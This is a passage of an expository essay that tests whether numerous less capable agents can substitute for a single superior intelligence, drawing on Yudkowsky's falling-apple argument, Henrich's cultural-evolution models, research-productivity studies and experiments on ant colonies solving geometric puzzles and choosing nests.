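However, some of the thirty were exceptional, such as Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré. Each discovery was also within reach of at least one other person working alone. The comparison shows that Kelvin made more discoveries than most people, like the therapist who sees ten times as many patients. It doesn't show that thirty scientists could together make a discovery too hard for any one of them.

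Multiples are also mostly evidence about discoveries that were already within reach. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz pointed out that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing other researchers to find the structure of DNA, and argued that any competent person with the right tools would have found it within months. Another commenter asked how many times anyone could expect general relativity to be invented.

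Physicists found a second route to Einstein's equations. From the 1950s, Richard Feynman and others derived them by treating gravity as the effect of a particle, as physicists do with other forces in quantum theory. Without Einstein, particle physicists might therefore have reached general relativity some decades later. But Feynman and the others already knew which equations they were aiming for, and they too were exceptional physicists.

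### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent mind would not have needed the decades or the colleagues. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, in a pattern that can be read as binary digits. After about six weeks, people have just over four million digits, and the signal stops for ten years.

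The world's scientists work out that the digits form a picture of objects in a universe with five spatial dimensions. Another picture arrives each decade. By the third picture they have a good theory of how the objects move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens who are running our universe on a computer. Humanity gains control of the aliens' world in three of their days, or half a billion years for us.

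The story's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames are enough to see that an object is accelerating.

The superior intelligence in the story is a civilisation, so the story is a poor example for arguing that only a single great mind can do such things. Humanity outwits the aliens because it has many people and far more time. But it also has far more Einsteins than we do, so we can't tell from the story how much of its success is due to them and how much to everyone else.

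*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, replies to the claim about the apple. It accepts that a few frames could reveal solid objects, three dimensions and acceleration. But two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force about ten billion times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a webcam would not show that masses attract. To infer this attraction, an observer would have to imagine an unseen body vastly heavier than anything in the picture, though a constant downward push would explain the fall more simply. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury even to find a fault in Newton's law. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations, whose programs contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity.

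A commenter answered that Newton's law is also an approximate consequence of general relativity, so evidence for the law doesn't favour Newton over Einstein. Einstein's theory might look just as simple to a mind with better mathematics. This is a fair defence of the modest claim that a superintelligence would consider the theory, but it doesn't show how the observer could tell that the theory was true. The observer would need other observations for that.

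*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) objects instead that even if three frames contained enough information, a mind would have to extract it one step at a time, and some chains of reasoning may be very long. For example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through several hundred cities, but finding it can take an impractical amount of computation. The essay acknowledges that this comparison doesn't prove that learning physics is similarly hard.

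Its more important point is that minds skip steps by reusing what they already know. Most people multiply large numbers using a table they memorised as children, rather than by repeated addition. A mind with no prior knowledge would have no such shortcuts. If much of what we call intelligence is stored knowledge, that knowledge can come from other people, and a large population might accumulate more of it than any individual could.

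### Culture as a collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the planet because they learn from one another across generations, in what he calls a collective brain, and that they are not especially clever on their own. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely.

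Henrich also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on social tasks such as learning by watching. Toddlers are still developing, though, so the result is weak evidence of how adults would compare.

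In 2004 Henrich published a model of how population size affects a skill. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of N. Most copies fall short, by an amount a that is larger for harder skills. The copies also vary, by an amount b, so a few learners surpass their teacher. Average skill then changes in each generation by:

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The population keeps the skill only if N is at least e^(a/b − 0.577), which is about 1,700 people if a/b is 8 and about 4,600 if it is 9. In this model a large population can make up for imperfect learners, but each further increase of one in a/b multiplies the necessary population by 2.7. A small improvement in how well individuals learn can therefore reduce the number of people needed by thousands.

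In 2013, Maxime Derex, who later ran the wheel experiment, and three colleagues tested the effect of group size. Groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people played a computer game in which they could make fairly simple arrowheads or more complicated fishing nets. Players first watched a demonstration of both and could later learn from others in their group. The larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved existing designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills.

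The experiment supports Henrich's account of how groups preserve and improve skills. But a group of 16 is also more likely than a pair to contain one very good player for the rest to copy. An ordinary person who paid attention could make the nets, so the experiment doesn't show that a large group could reach an idea that none of its members could grasp.

Henrich's main historical example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, roughly 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit was one of the simplest that anthropologists have recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both practices had disappeared. Henrich argued that the population was too small and isolated to maintain its more difficult skills.

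Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read reply that the Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed. Seals and shellfish could have been better food than fish, for example. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence for a general link between population and technology is weak, and that the models depend on doubtful assumptions about whom people copy.

Comparisons between societies give conflicting results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that among ten Pacific island societies, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. The counts ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii. Among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, studies have often found that environmental risk predicts tools better than population does. Tasmania is a single case with several plausible explanations, so it gives the argument only limited support.

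### One-time gains

If Henrich is right, the gap between people and chimpanzees is weaker evidence about raw intelligence than it seems. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously because he wants to know whether an AI could surpass people as far as people surpass chimpanzees. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better. If he credits more of our success to those advantages, he has to credit less of it to better brains.

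His imaginary critic objects that the advantages can't be separated, since chimpanzees with perfect communication would still lack linear algebra. Yudkowsky then follows the argument through several more replies:

1. Speech and writing still changed what intelligence could achieve, by letting thought build up across populations and centuries. This may have been a threshold that people could cross only once, in which case larger brains won't bring another gain of the same size.
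2. But people may have barely crossed it. They cannot copy a skill from one head to another, or make a thousand telepathic Einsteins.
3. Even so, the first small step may have brought most of the benefit.
4. If it did, it is hard to explain why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech.

Simple arithmetic shows how the third reply could be true. Suppose a society's output is the number of its members multiplied by the share of each one's thinking that others can build on. A thousand people who share 1% then produce 10 units, while a hundred million who share nothing produce none. But a much larger population can outproduce a small one that communicates perfectly, even if it communicates badly itself. A hundred million people who share 1% produce a million units, compared with only 1,000 for a thousand people who share everything.

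Yudkowsky considers a second possible threshold, the ability to think in abstractions. He finds it less plausible that humans have already gained most of the benefits of this one, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and he suspects that some never could learn it. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts strongly that there are none left to cross. He also admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

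The most useful part of the exchange for the substitution claim is the critic's point that no number of chimpanzees would have produced what humans have achieved. This is compatible with Henrich's view that culture explains most human achievement if numbers, communication and individual ability multiply one another. More of one can then make up for less of another, but only while none of them is zero. Neither view establishes how much ability a population needs before numbers can make up for what its members lack. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle this, because the two species differ in all three respects at once.

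### What more researchers produce

The growth of modern science is a better comparison, because the number of researchers has grown while human brains have stayed much the same. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

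These figures depend on measuring progress as a percentage, so going from a billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher would now be achieving far more than before. Using percentages is reasonable for studying economic growth, but it doesn't directly measure how much researchers discover.

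Economists often describe the process with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In a simple form, the number of new ideas produced in a year is:

c × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas, but if λ is 0.5, producing twice as many ideas takes four times as many researchers. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easiest discoveries have already been made.

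The size of a team may also affect the kind of ideas it produces. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it was based on, which suggests that it had replaced that work. As teams grew from one member to 50, the disruptiveness of the typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles. The pattern also appeared when they compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so it isn't simply that more original people prefer to work alone.

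But citations are an indirect sign of originality, and teams of different sizes choose different problems. A large team may form because a field already has a good idea that needs expensive testing. For example, general relativity predicts gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, and more than 1,000 authors signed the 2016 paper announcing their first direct detection. The work of building and running the detectors divided well among many specialists, as rocket building did, even though very few people had worked on the original theory.

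### Harder problems or worse organisation

If poor organisation explains the falling productivity of researchers, a better-organised crowd could achieve much more, which would support the substitution claim. If the problems have become harder, adding researchers may achieve little however they are organised. Yudkowsky favours the first explanation and suggests several mechanisms. New ideas may have to wait for an older generation to retire, as the physicist Max Planck believed. An organisation may also have room for only a few people to do important work, which would explain why a company of ten can seem as innovative as one of ten thousand. He says the mechanism behind this second idea isn't overwhelmingly plausible.

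Goetz, who blames the limited number of discoveries a field can absorb, adds that researchers mostly read papers others have already cited, so new ones may go unnoticed. Another commenter asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in 1700. Hardly anyone would expect it to, which suggests that the extra scientists contribute something.

Jones's equation shows that both explanations fit the same figures. Chips improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, there was no duplication and progress must have become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, the increase in researchers raised useful effort only about 4.2-fold, so progress became about 4.2 times harder. Researchers and existing ideas have usually increased together, so we can't determine λ from their past growth alone.

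To separate the two, we need a case in which a field's organisation changes while its problems stay the same. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues (2019) found one in the early deaths of 452 leading life scientists. After one of these scientists died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This supports Planck's suspicion that eminent people can keep others out. But an 8% increase is tiny compared with an 18-fold fall in productivity, so this failure of organisation can explain only a small part of the fall.

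## What ant colonies can solve

Biologists can give the same puzzle to one ant, to seven and to 80 to see what the additional ants contribute. A similar test of a scientific field would require rerunning it with a tenth of its researchers, which nobody can do. Ants also make a cleaner test than companies or research teams, whose successes may depend on a few brilliant members, because a colony cannot recruit such members.

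### One puzzle for ants and people

Groups and their members usually face different problems, which makes it hard to compare their abilities. A neuron, for example, has no task in common with a brain. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move under their own power, therefore recommends puzzles that work at any size. Ants face such a puzzle whenever they bring food home, because one ant with a crumb and a team with a large insect both have to get their load through a narrow entrance.

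Ofer Feinerman's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel built a puzzle in which ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*). Computer scientists call this a piano-movers problem. The T fits through the slits only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end into the first slit, is wrong.

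The ants were longhorn crazy ants, a common black species about 3 millimetres long that dashes around erratically. The load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second slit. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), ants tried the puzzle alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26, with a larger arena and a load on wheels.

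Some of the human groups had to work much as ants do. They could not speak or gesture, and they wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They could pull the load only by handles, which contained meters that recorded the force and direction of each person's pull.

The blogger Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, estimated the success rates from the charts in the paper:

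| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half eventually solved it |
| About 80 ants | All solved it, given enough attempts |
| One person | About 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in silent groups | About 17% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in talking groups | About 75% solved it in under 13 attempts |

The rows for ants and people use different measures, so results can be compared only within each species. Ants did much better in larger groups, while people who couldn't talk did much worse in groups than alone.

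Larger groups of ants could do better partly because more ants try the puzzle, even if they don't cooperate. Suppose 5% of lone ants can solve it. If 80 ants each tried separately, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded, close to the perfect record of the large groups. Seven separate ants would have only a 30% chance, but real groups of seven succeeded about half the time. On that assumption, the small groups give better evidence than the large ones that the ants gained from working together.

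### How a group of ants remembers

The way the load moved is stronger evidence of cooperation. Small groups jerked it about almost at random and often got caught in dead ends. Large groups moved it smoothly, and when it hit a wall it slid along until it reached an opening. People can get out of many mazes in a similar way, by keeping one hand on the wall. That method can send someone round in a loop, but the ants' load sometimes drifted away from the wall and met it again somewhere else, which broke the loop.

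No ant needs to know any of this. According to Dreyer and colleagues, each ant follows two simple rules:

1. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls it towards the nest for about ten seconds.
2. After that, she pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving at the point where she is holding it.

A newcomer is useful because she has just been walking freely and knows where the nest is. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* (Gelblum et al., 2015) examined how such briefly informed ants steer a carrying group. The other ants keep the load moving in the same direction. If all pull equally hard, one ant provides about 14% of the pull in a group of seven but only about 1% in a group of 80, so a large group doesn't change direction every time an ant joins or lets go.

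The load therefore keeps moving in the same direction for longer than any single ant would keep pulling it. Dreyer and colleagues call this a short-term collective memory. Their computer simulation of ants following these rules closely reproduced the real groups' performance. The biologist Tomer Czaczkes called the discovery of this memory "extremely exciting" in a commentary on the experiment, *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants* (2025).

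The rules can produce more complicated behaviour than their simplicity suggests. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that when an obstacle blocks the direct way home, the group stops heading for the nest and swings the load from side to side in a nearly regular rhythm, which often carries it past the end of the obstacle. The load would not swing like this if every ant knew the way to the nest and the load moved in the average direction of their efforts. The study explains the swinging by the balance between informed ants and ants that go along with the movement, an explanation that doesn't require any ant to sense the obstacle.

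However, the same persistence makes a very large group hard to steer. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025), researchers attached loads of different sizes to a hinge and used a small robot to pull on them with about the force of an ant. Groups of two to four ants moved the load erratically and hardly turned it, while larger groups moved it in a more orderly way. The groups responded most to the robot at an intermediate size, near the transition from disordered to orderly movement, because small groups couldn't follow its pull for long and very large ones mostly kept moving as they already were.

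### Which comparison the ants won

People did better than ants on average. Their results overlapped only slightly, with the best ant groups doing better than the slowest human groups. Many news reports nevertheless said that ants had beaten people. For example, The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* reported that groups of ants defeated groups of people, which is wrong as a general summary.

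The ants beat people in how much they gained from working in groups. Ants did much better in groups than alone, people who could talk did only slightly better, and people who couldn't talk did worse. But the ants started from a much lower level, and Feinerman himself told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does.

His remark matters more for the substitution claim than the headline does. Unlike the tests AI Impacts surveyed, this experiment compared 80 ants with one person far more able than any of them, and the person usually won. The person remembered what had failed and planned a fairly direct route, while the ants needed many more collisions with the walls to find one. A better-organised group of ants might close the gap, but the robot experiment gives some reason to doubt that adding more ants would.

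The silent condition was also much harder on people than on ants, because people normally coordinate by talking. Crazy ants normally coordinate their carrying through the load itself, which they could still do in the experiment. They also use scent, but it would have been nearly useless in this puzzle.

The meters in the handles showed how the silent groups went wrong. A few people pulled first, the load moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else quickly joined in. In effect, this early majority vote decided the move, and it favoured "greedy" moves that seemed to lead straight to the exit. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people may have backed the move they expected others to choose, even when they privately thought another was better. People in large groups also couldn't see the whole arena from where they stood.

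Groups that could talk often discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it, which let members argue for less obvious moves. According to the Weizmann Institute, they still did only about as well as their average member, and worse than their best. Dreyer and colleagues infer that talking did not help them recognise who was good at the puzzle. Laughlin's trios, by contrast, beat the best of three individuals at breaking a letter code. Giancotti adds that the puzzle groups did not have a day to think, or pencil and paper, as people usually do when they tackle a difficult geometric problem together.

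### Harder loads and random mazes

If a group's advantage comes from coordination, it should grow as the puzzle gets harder. Feinerman's laboratory tested this in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, using loads shaped like the letters I, T and H. iDNES.cz's *Mravenci potvrdili rčení víc hlav víc ví* describes five puzzles, three in which each load had to pass through a single slit and two in which the T and the H had to pass through two.

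The researchers built each puzzle in several sizes for groups of different sizes. They kept the weight of the load per ant the same throughout, so that a large group would not win simply by being stronger. The advantage of numbers depended on the shape:

- With the I, nearly all sizes of group did about equally well.
- With the T, medium-sized groups began to outperform small ones.
- With the H, only the largest groups had a substantial advantage.
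- With two slits, the ants eventually succeeded with both loads, though often by a route far longer than the shortest one. Larger groups did markedly better, especially with the H.

The team then tried to reproduce these results in simulations. The simplest one treated the nest as if it were downhill. Popular Science reports that Feinerman compared it to tilting the maze and shaking it until the load drops out. This simulation matched the ants on the easy puzzles but not the hard ones.

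The simulation improved when the researchers made it more like a team of ants, for instance by applying the force at a different point on the load every few seconds. But it matched the ants only when the researchers adjusted its settings for each maze, whereas the ants seemed to use the same rules for all five. Infobae's *Un estudio con laberintos y hormigas indica que la inteligencia colectiva* (2026) suggested in its headline that collective intelligence could surpass the best AI models. The study doesn't support this, because it compared the ants with a physics simulation of a load being pulled and shaken, not with an advanced AI system.

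It is also unclear whether the ants' flexibility comes from their individual brains or from the collective. Feinerman said his team still wants to find out, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Большие группы муравьев справляются со сложными задачами лучше компьютерной модели* (2026).

An earlier experiment suggests that both contribute. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered small cubes at random over a board 70 centimetres long and 50 wide. They left a silicone ring overnight in a bag of cat food, so that the ants would treat it as food, and put it at the side farthest from the nest. The ants had to carry the ring through the cubes. Each maze was new, so they could not have learned it.

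More cubes slowed the ants, but they could still get through when cubes covered 55% of the board, according to eLife, which published the study. At 60%, most mazes had no route wide enough for the ring, so the ants coped with mazes nearly as dense as could be solved.

Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with a "pinball" simulation, in which the load drifted towards the nest and bounced off the cubes. The simulated load often got stuck in pockets that were closed on the nest side. To get out, the load has to move away from the nest, so something must counteract the general pull towards it. The researchers concluded that individual ants who knew about the surroundings beyond the load were steering it out.

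This conclusion is less certain for deep traps, because the analysis of how far the ants travelled to escape covers 73 cases in the shallowest group but only four in one of the two deepest groups and one in the other. The journal's reviewers also questioned the claim that the leading ants could use information from about 10 centimetres away, which is more than 30 times the length of an ant.

If the conclusion is right, the group succeeds by combining its strength and persistence with a few better-informed ants' knowledge of the route. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that collective motion helps the ants roll a load over rocks and keep it heading for the nest, but would leave them stuck in dead ends. Individual ants then use their knowledge of the area to free the group. Any ant that has just walked around the obstacle could do this, so the informed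 ants are not exceptional.

Other ants can also change the maze. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes an experiment in which researchers filled a corridor with beads. Single ants could walk between the beads, but a large load could not get through until workers had dragged most of the beads away. The median load took 182.3 seconds to pass, compared with 12.8 seconds through an empty corridor. The workers mainly cleared beads ahead of the load, on the side towards the nest.

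### How a colony chooses a nest

In all these experiments, the load connects the ants physically. When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants moves to a new nest, its members have to agree at a distance. These ants are 2 or 3 millimetres long and live in groups of up to a few hundred, in rock crevices or hollow acorns. Such nests break easily, so colonies often have to move. Biologists can watch the whole process in the laboratory by taking the roof off a nest and offering several replacements.

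Stephen Pratt, Nigel Franks and their colleagues worked out the steps in a series of studies:

1. **Scouting.** About a third of the workers go out to search. A scout who finds a cavity explores it, and prefers one that is dark inside and roomy, with a small entrance.
2. **Tandem runs.** After a pause, she goes home and leads one other ant to the site. The follower keeps tapping her with its antennae, and she waits if it falls behind. The better the site, the shorter the pause before she starts. The follower then inspects the site and may begin to lead others.
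3. **Quorum.** Each time a scout returns to the new site, she can judge how many nestmates are there by how often she bumps into them. She keeps leading tandem runs until the number is high enough.
4. **Carrying.** Once there is a quorum, she stops leading ants and starts picking them up. She carries the rest of the workers, the young and the queen to the new nest, one at a time. Carrying is about three times as fast as a tandem run.

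Most ants in the colony never see the alternative nests and are carried to the new one by other ants. Each scout influences the result by recruiting others, so the choice isn't a majority vote, and no ant counts opinions at the end. A scout can judge support in the colony for the new nest only by how crowded the nest feels.

The quorum keeps one hasty scout from moving everyone to a bad site. Franks and colleagues (2003) found that colonies in harsh conditions, such as wind blowing across their ruined nest, accepted a smaller quorum. These colonies moved sooner but made more mistakes.

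### When the colony is the better judge

A lone *Temnothorax* worker can also choose a nest, so biologists can compare her with a colony on the same decision. Takao Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues (2013) did this in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult but not when it is easy*. They offered a choice between two nests that let in different amounts of light, and varied the size of the difference.

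Colonies chose the better of the two nests more often than single ants did when the nests were almost equally dark, but less often when one was much darker than the other. Sasaki and his colleagues explained both results by positive feedback, in which ants that have accepted a site bring more ants to it, who then bring still more.

Suppose each site starts with one scout, and the number of ants at a site grows by a fixed percentage in each round of recruitment. The colony moves to whichever site first reaches a quorum of 20.

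| Site | Growth per round | Rounds needed for a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 17 |
| Slightly worse | 15% | 22 |
| Much worse | 10% | 32 |

If scouts find the good site and the slightly worse one at the same time, the good site wins by five rounds. No ant has to compare the two, as long as each is slightly quicker to recruit to the good site, because that difference compounds. A lone ant that can barely tell the sites apart chooses almost at random.

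But if the scouts find the much worse site 16 rounds before the good one, the worse site reaches its quorum first and the colony moves in. A lone ant who had seen both would hardly ever make that mistake, because the difference is obvious. Feedback amplifies any early lead, whether it comes from a real difference in quality or an accident of timing. When the choice is hard, the colony gains more from amplifying the real difference than it loses from the accidents. But a single ant is almost always right on an easy choice, so the colony has little to gain there and can still be misled by bad timing.

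These percentages are illustrations, and real recruitment is much less regular. Still, the difficult comparison is some of the best evidence that many ants together can make up for limited individual ability, because the colony made distinctions that its members could not reliably make alone. But the ability it replaced was modest, and each ant must already be slightly more likely to favour the better nest. If the ants could not sense light, the feedback would have no difference to amplify.

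### Too many options and misleading ones

Colonies also choose better than single ants when there are many options. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt offered single ants and colonies either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight, four good and four poor. Both chose fairly well between two nests, but with eight, single ants chose much worse while colonies chose about as well as before.

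Sasaki and Pratt traced this to the number of nests each ant had to visit. A lone ant visited many of them and seems to have been overwhelmed. In a colony, each scout inspected only a few nests, but together the scouts covered all eight. This is a simple form of decomposition. Nobody assigned nests to scouts, and the division worked because an ant can judge one nest without knowing anything about the other seven.

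Dividing the work in this way also protects a colony from decoys. A decoy is an option nobody should choose but that changes how people see the others. For example, a shopper torn between a cheap camera and a good one may lean towards the good one after seeing a third that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more. For ants, the equivalent is a choice between a darker nest with a wide entrance and a brighter nest with a narrow one, plus a third nest that is clearly worse than one of these but not the other.

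Edwards and Pratt (2009) found that decoys of this kind did not change colonies' preferences between the original two nests. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) also tested single ants and found that decoys did change their preferences. Colonies probably resist decoys because most of their scouts visit too few nests for one nest to affect how they judge another.

The colony is therefore consistent partly because its members know little. This hurts the colony when one nest is obviously better, because many of the ants that accept the worse nest have never seen the better one.

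### When a colony decides to leave

A larger colony may also make different decisions without making better ones. For *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* (2022), Asaf Gal and Daniel Kronauer kept clonal raider ants, whose workers are nearly identical genetically, in a nest they could heat from below. As the temperature rose, the ants grew restless, and at a certain point the whole colony left the nest together.

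That point depended on how many ants there were. Colonies of 36 workers left at about 34°C, while colonies of 200 stayed until it was above 36°C. The ants were of the same kind in both cases, and probably none of them knew how large her colony was.

Gal and Kronauer explain the difference with a model in which heat makes each ant more likely to leave, while the nestmates around her make her more likely to stay. The nestmates' influence is stronger in a larger colony, so it takes more heat to make the ants leave. Once enough ants have started to go, the others follow.

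The experiment is good evidence that a colony can have a threshold of its own, but it doesn't show that 36°C is a better limit than 34°C, so it isn't evidence that numbers improve a colony's judgement. Larger colonies might have good reason to wait, since moving exposes more young to danger, or the higher limit might be a side effect of how ants influence one another.

### How colonies fail

Even ants that cooperate well often lose efficiency when they work together. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport by the ant Novomessor cockerelli*, note that groups often carry loads more slowly than single ants carry small ones. They suspected that ants on different sides of a load hinder one another because some must walk backwards or sideways. Their experiments with groups of one to four desert ants did not support this explanation, and the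 cause remains uncertain.

Some species coordinate much worse than crazy ants. *Food Transport of Red Imported Fire Ants* describes how fire ants moved pieces of food on tree trunks. In every video of several ants sharing a load, they often pulled it in different directions, so it moved slowly or stopped. Some larger pieces did not move in 80 minutes, although the ants were cutting fragments off them. Steiner would have called this wasted effort process loss. Fire ants are numerous enough, but they seem to lack the rule that makes a crazy ant stop pulling her own way after ten seconds.

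Positive feedback causes a more stubborn kind of failure. Many ants mark their route to food with a scent, or pheromone, and others follow it and add their own. In experiments with a bridge that split into two equal branches, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) found that a simple formula described the choices of Argentine ants. If A ants have already taken the left branch and B the right, the next ant goes left with probability:

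(20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

The first ant is equally likely to go left or right. If eight of the first ten go left, the next has a 62% chance of going left too. After 100 have gone left and 20 right, the chance is 90%. Nearly all the traffic usually ends up on one branch, even though neither is better.

This habit is useful when one branch is shorter, because ants that take it return sooner and its scent builds up faster. But Simon Goss and colleagues (1989) found that if they added the short branch half an hour after the long one, the colony usually stayed with the long one. The few ants that tried the short branch couldn't lay enough scent to compete with the trail already on the long one.

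Ralph Beckers and colleagues (1990) let colonies of the black garden ant establish a trail to a weak sugar solution, then offered a much stronger one. The colonies kept going to the weak solution. Pavement ants, whose scouts also lead groups of nestmates to food, switched to the stronger one. An individual garden ant can taste which solution is sweeter, so in this case the colony did worse than its members' senses would allow.

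Errors can help a colony out of this trap. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues (2009) found that colonies of big-headed ants could move to a better option when conditions changed, and argued that mistakes in following the trail helped them do so. An ant that loses the trail sometimes finds something better, which a colony whose ants never strayed would have no way to discover.

Army ants rarely stray from the trail, and this can kill them. They are nearly blind and hunt in long columns, each ant following the scent of those in front. If the head of a column crosses its own trail, the ants may start to follow one another in a circle. In 1944 the psychologist T. C. Schneirla described several hundred army ants in Panama that heavy rain had cut off from their colony. They kept circling, and by the next day most were dead or dying.

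More ants would not have saved them, because each ant that passed strengthened the circular trail they were following. The naturalist William Beebe had earlier watched a much bigger mill in the forests of British Guiana, about 370 metres around, which took each ant two and a half hours to complete. It lasted two days, until a few tired workers wandered off the trail and others followed them into the forest.

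## Whether ant colonies support the claim

In the experiments on loads and nests, colonies did better than single ants at certain tasks. Some people draw a much larger conclusion by comparing a colony to a brain. They reason that if simple neurons can form an intelligent brain, simple ants may be able to form an intelligent colony. The World Economic Forum's *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony than you realised* (2019) describes both as sets of individuals whose simple chemical interactions produce the behaviour of the whole.

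### Aunt Hillary

The classic version of this comparison is a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's book about how minds arise from parts that don't think. An anteater describes his friend Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. He talks to her by drawing trails in the ground, and she answers by changing the trails her ants make. Each ant is stupid and doesn't understand the conversation, but the anteater considers Aunt Hillary one of the best-educated colonies he knows. She is unaware of her ants, just as people are unaware of their neurons.

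Hofstadter puts several levels between the ants and the colony. Ants form teams, teams form larger teams, and the largest teams act as symbols, which stand for things in the world. *Computing Networks* (2010) makes a similar point about real systems. It describes brains and swarms in the same terms and treats operating at several scales at once as their most relevant feature.

The same ants once belonged to a colony with a different personality, until a storm scattered them and the survivors regrouped as Aunt Hillary. On Hofstadter's account, a mind therefore depends on how its parts are organised, and the same parts can make up a different mind or none.

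This supports the substitution claim only for agents that are "suitably organised". Simple units can form an intelligent whole, as they do in brains, but a liver also has billions of cells and doesn't think. Aunt Hillary is a fictional colony, and biologists have not found a real one whose trails work as a language. To learn anything about real colonies, we have to ask how closely they resemble brains.

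### How many ants match one brain

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An ant is commonly estimated to have 250,000, though the number varies by species. By these figures, about 344,000 ants together have as many neurons as one human brain.

The figure for ants may be too high. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, estimated the number of brain cells in 32 species of ants, bees and wasps. They used a method Herculano-Houzel had developed for vertebrates, blending the brain into a soup and counting the cell nuclei. Ants had fewer cells than their relatives, probably because they don't fly and need less brain for vision and flight control. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists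 Studying Animal Brains*, reports that Gronenberg put one desert harvester ant at about 90,000 cells. At that rate, it would take about 956,000 ants to match a person.

Some colonies are larger than that. A big leafcutter colony can have five million workers with 90,000 cells each, for a total of 450 billion, five times the number of neurons in a human brain. No leafcutter colony shows five times a person's intelligence, so a large number of neurons can't be sufficient. This is also true within a single animal. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

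The colonies in the experiments had far fewer neurons than a person. Eighty ants with 250,000 neurons each have 20 million between them, so each person who beat them at the piano-movers puzzle had more than 4,000 times as many. A *Temnothorax* colony of 200 has about 50 million, fewer than a mouse. We therefore can't tell from these experiments what a colony with as many neurons as a person would do.

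### Connections, speed and learning

Neurons signal each other through junctions called synapses. A human brain has roughly 150 trillion of them, or about 1,700 per neuron, while a honeybee has about 1,000 per neuron. If ants also have about 1,000 per neuron, 344,000 ants would have 86 trillion synapses, more than half the human total.

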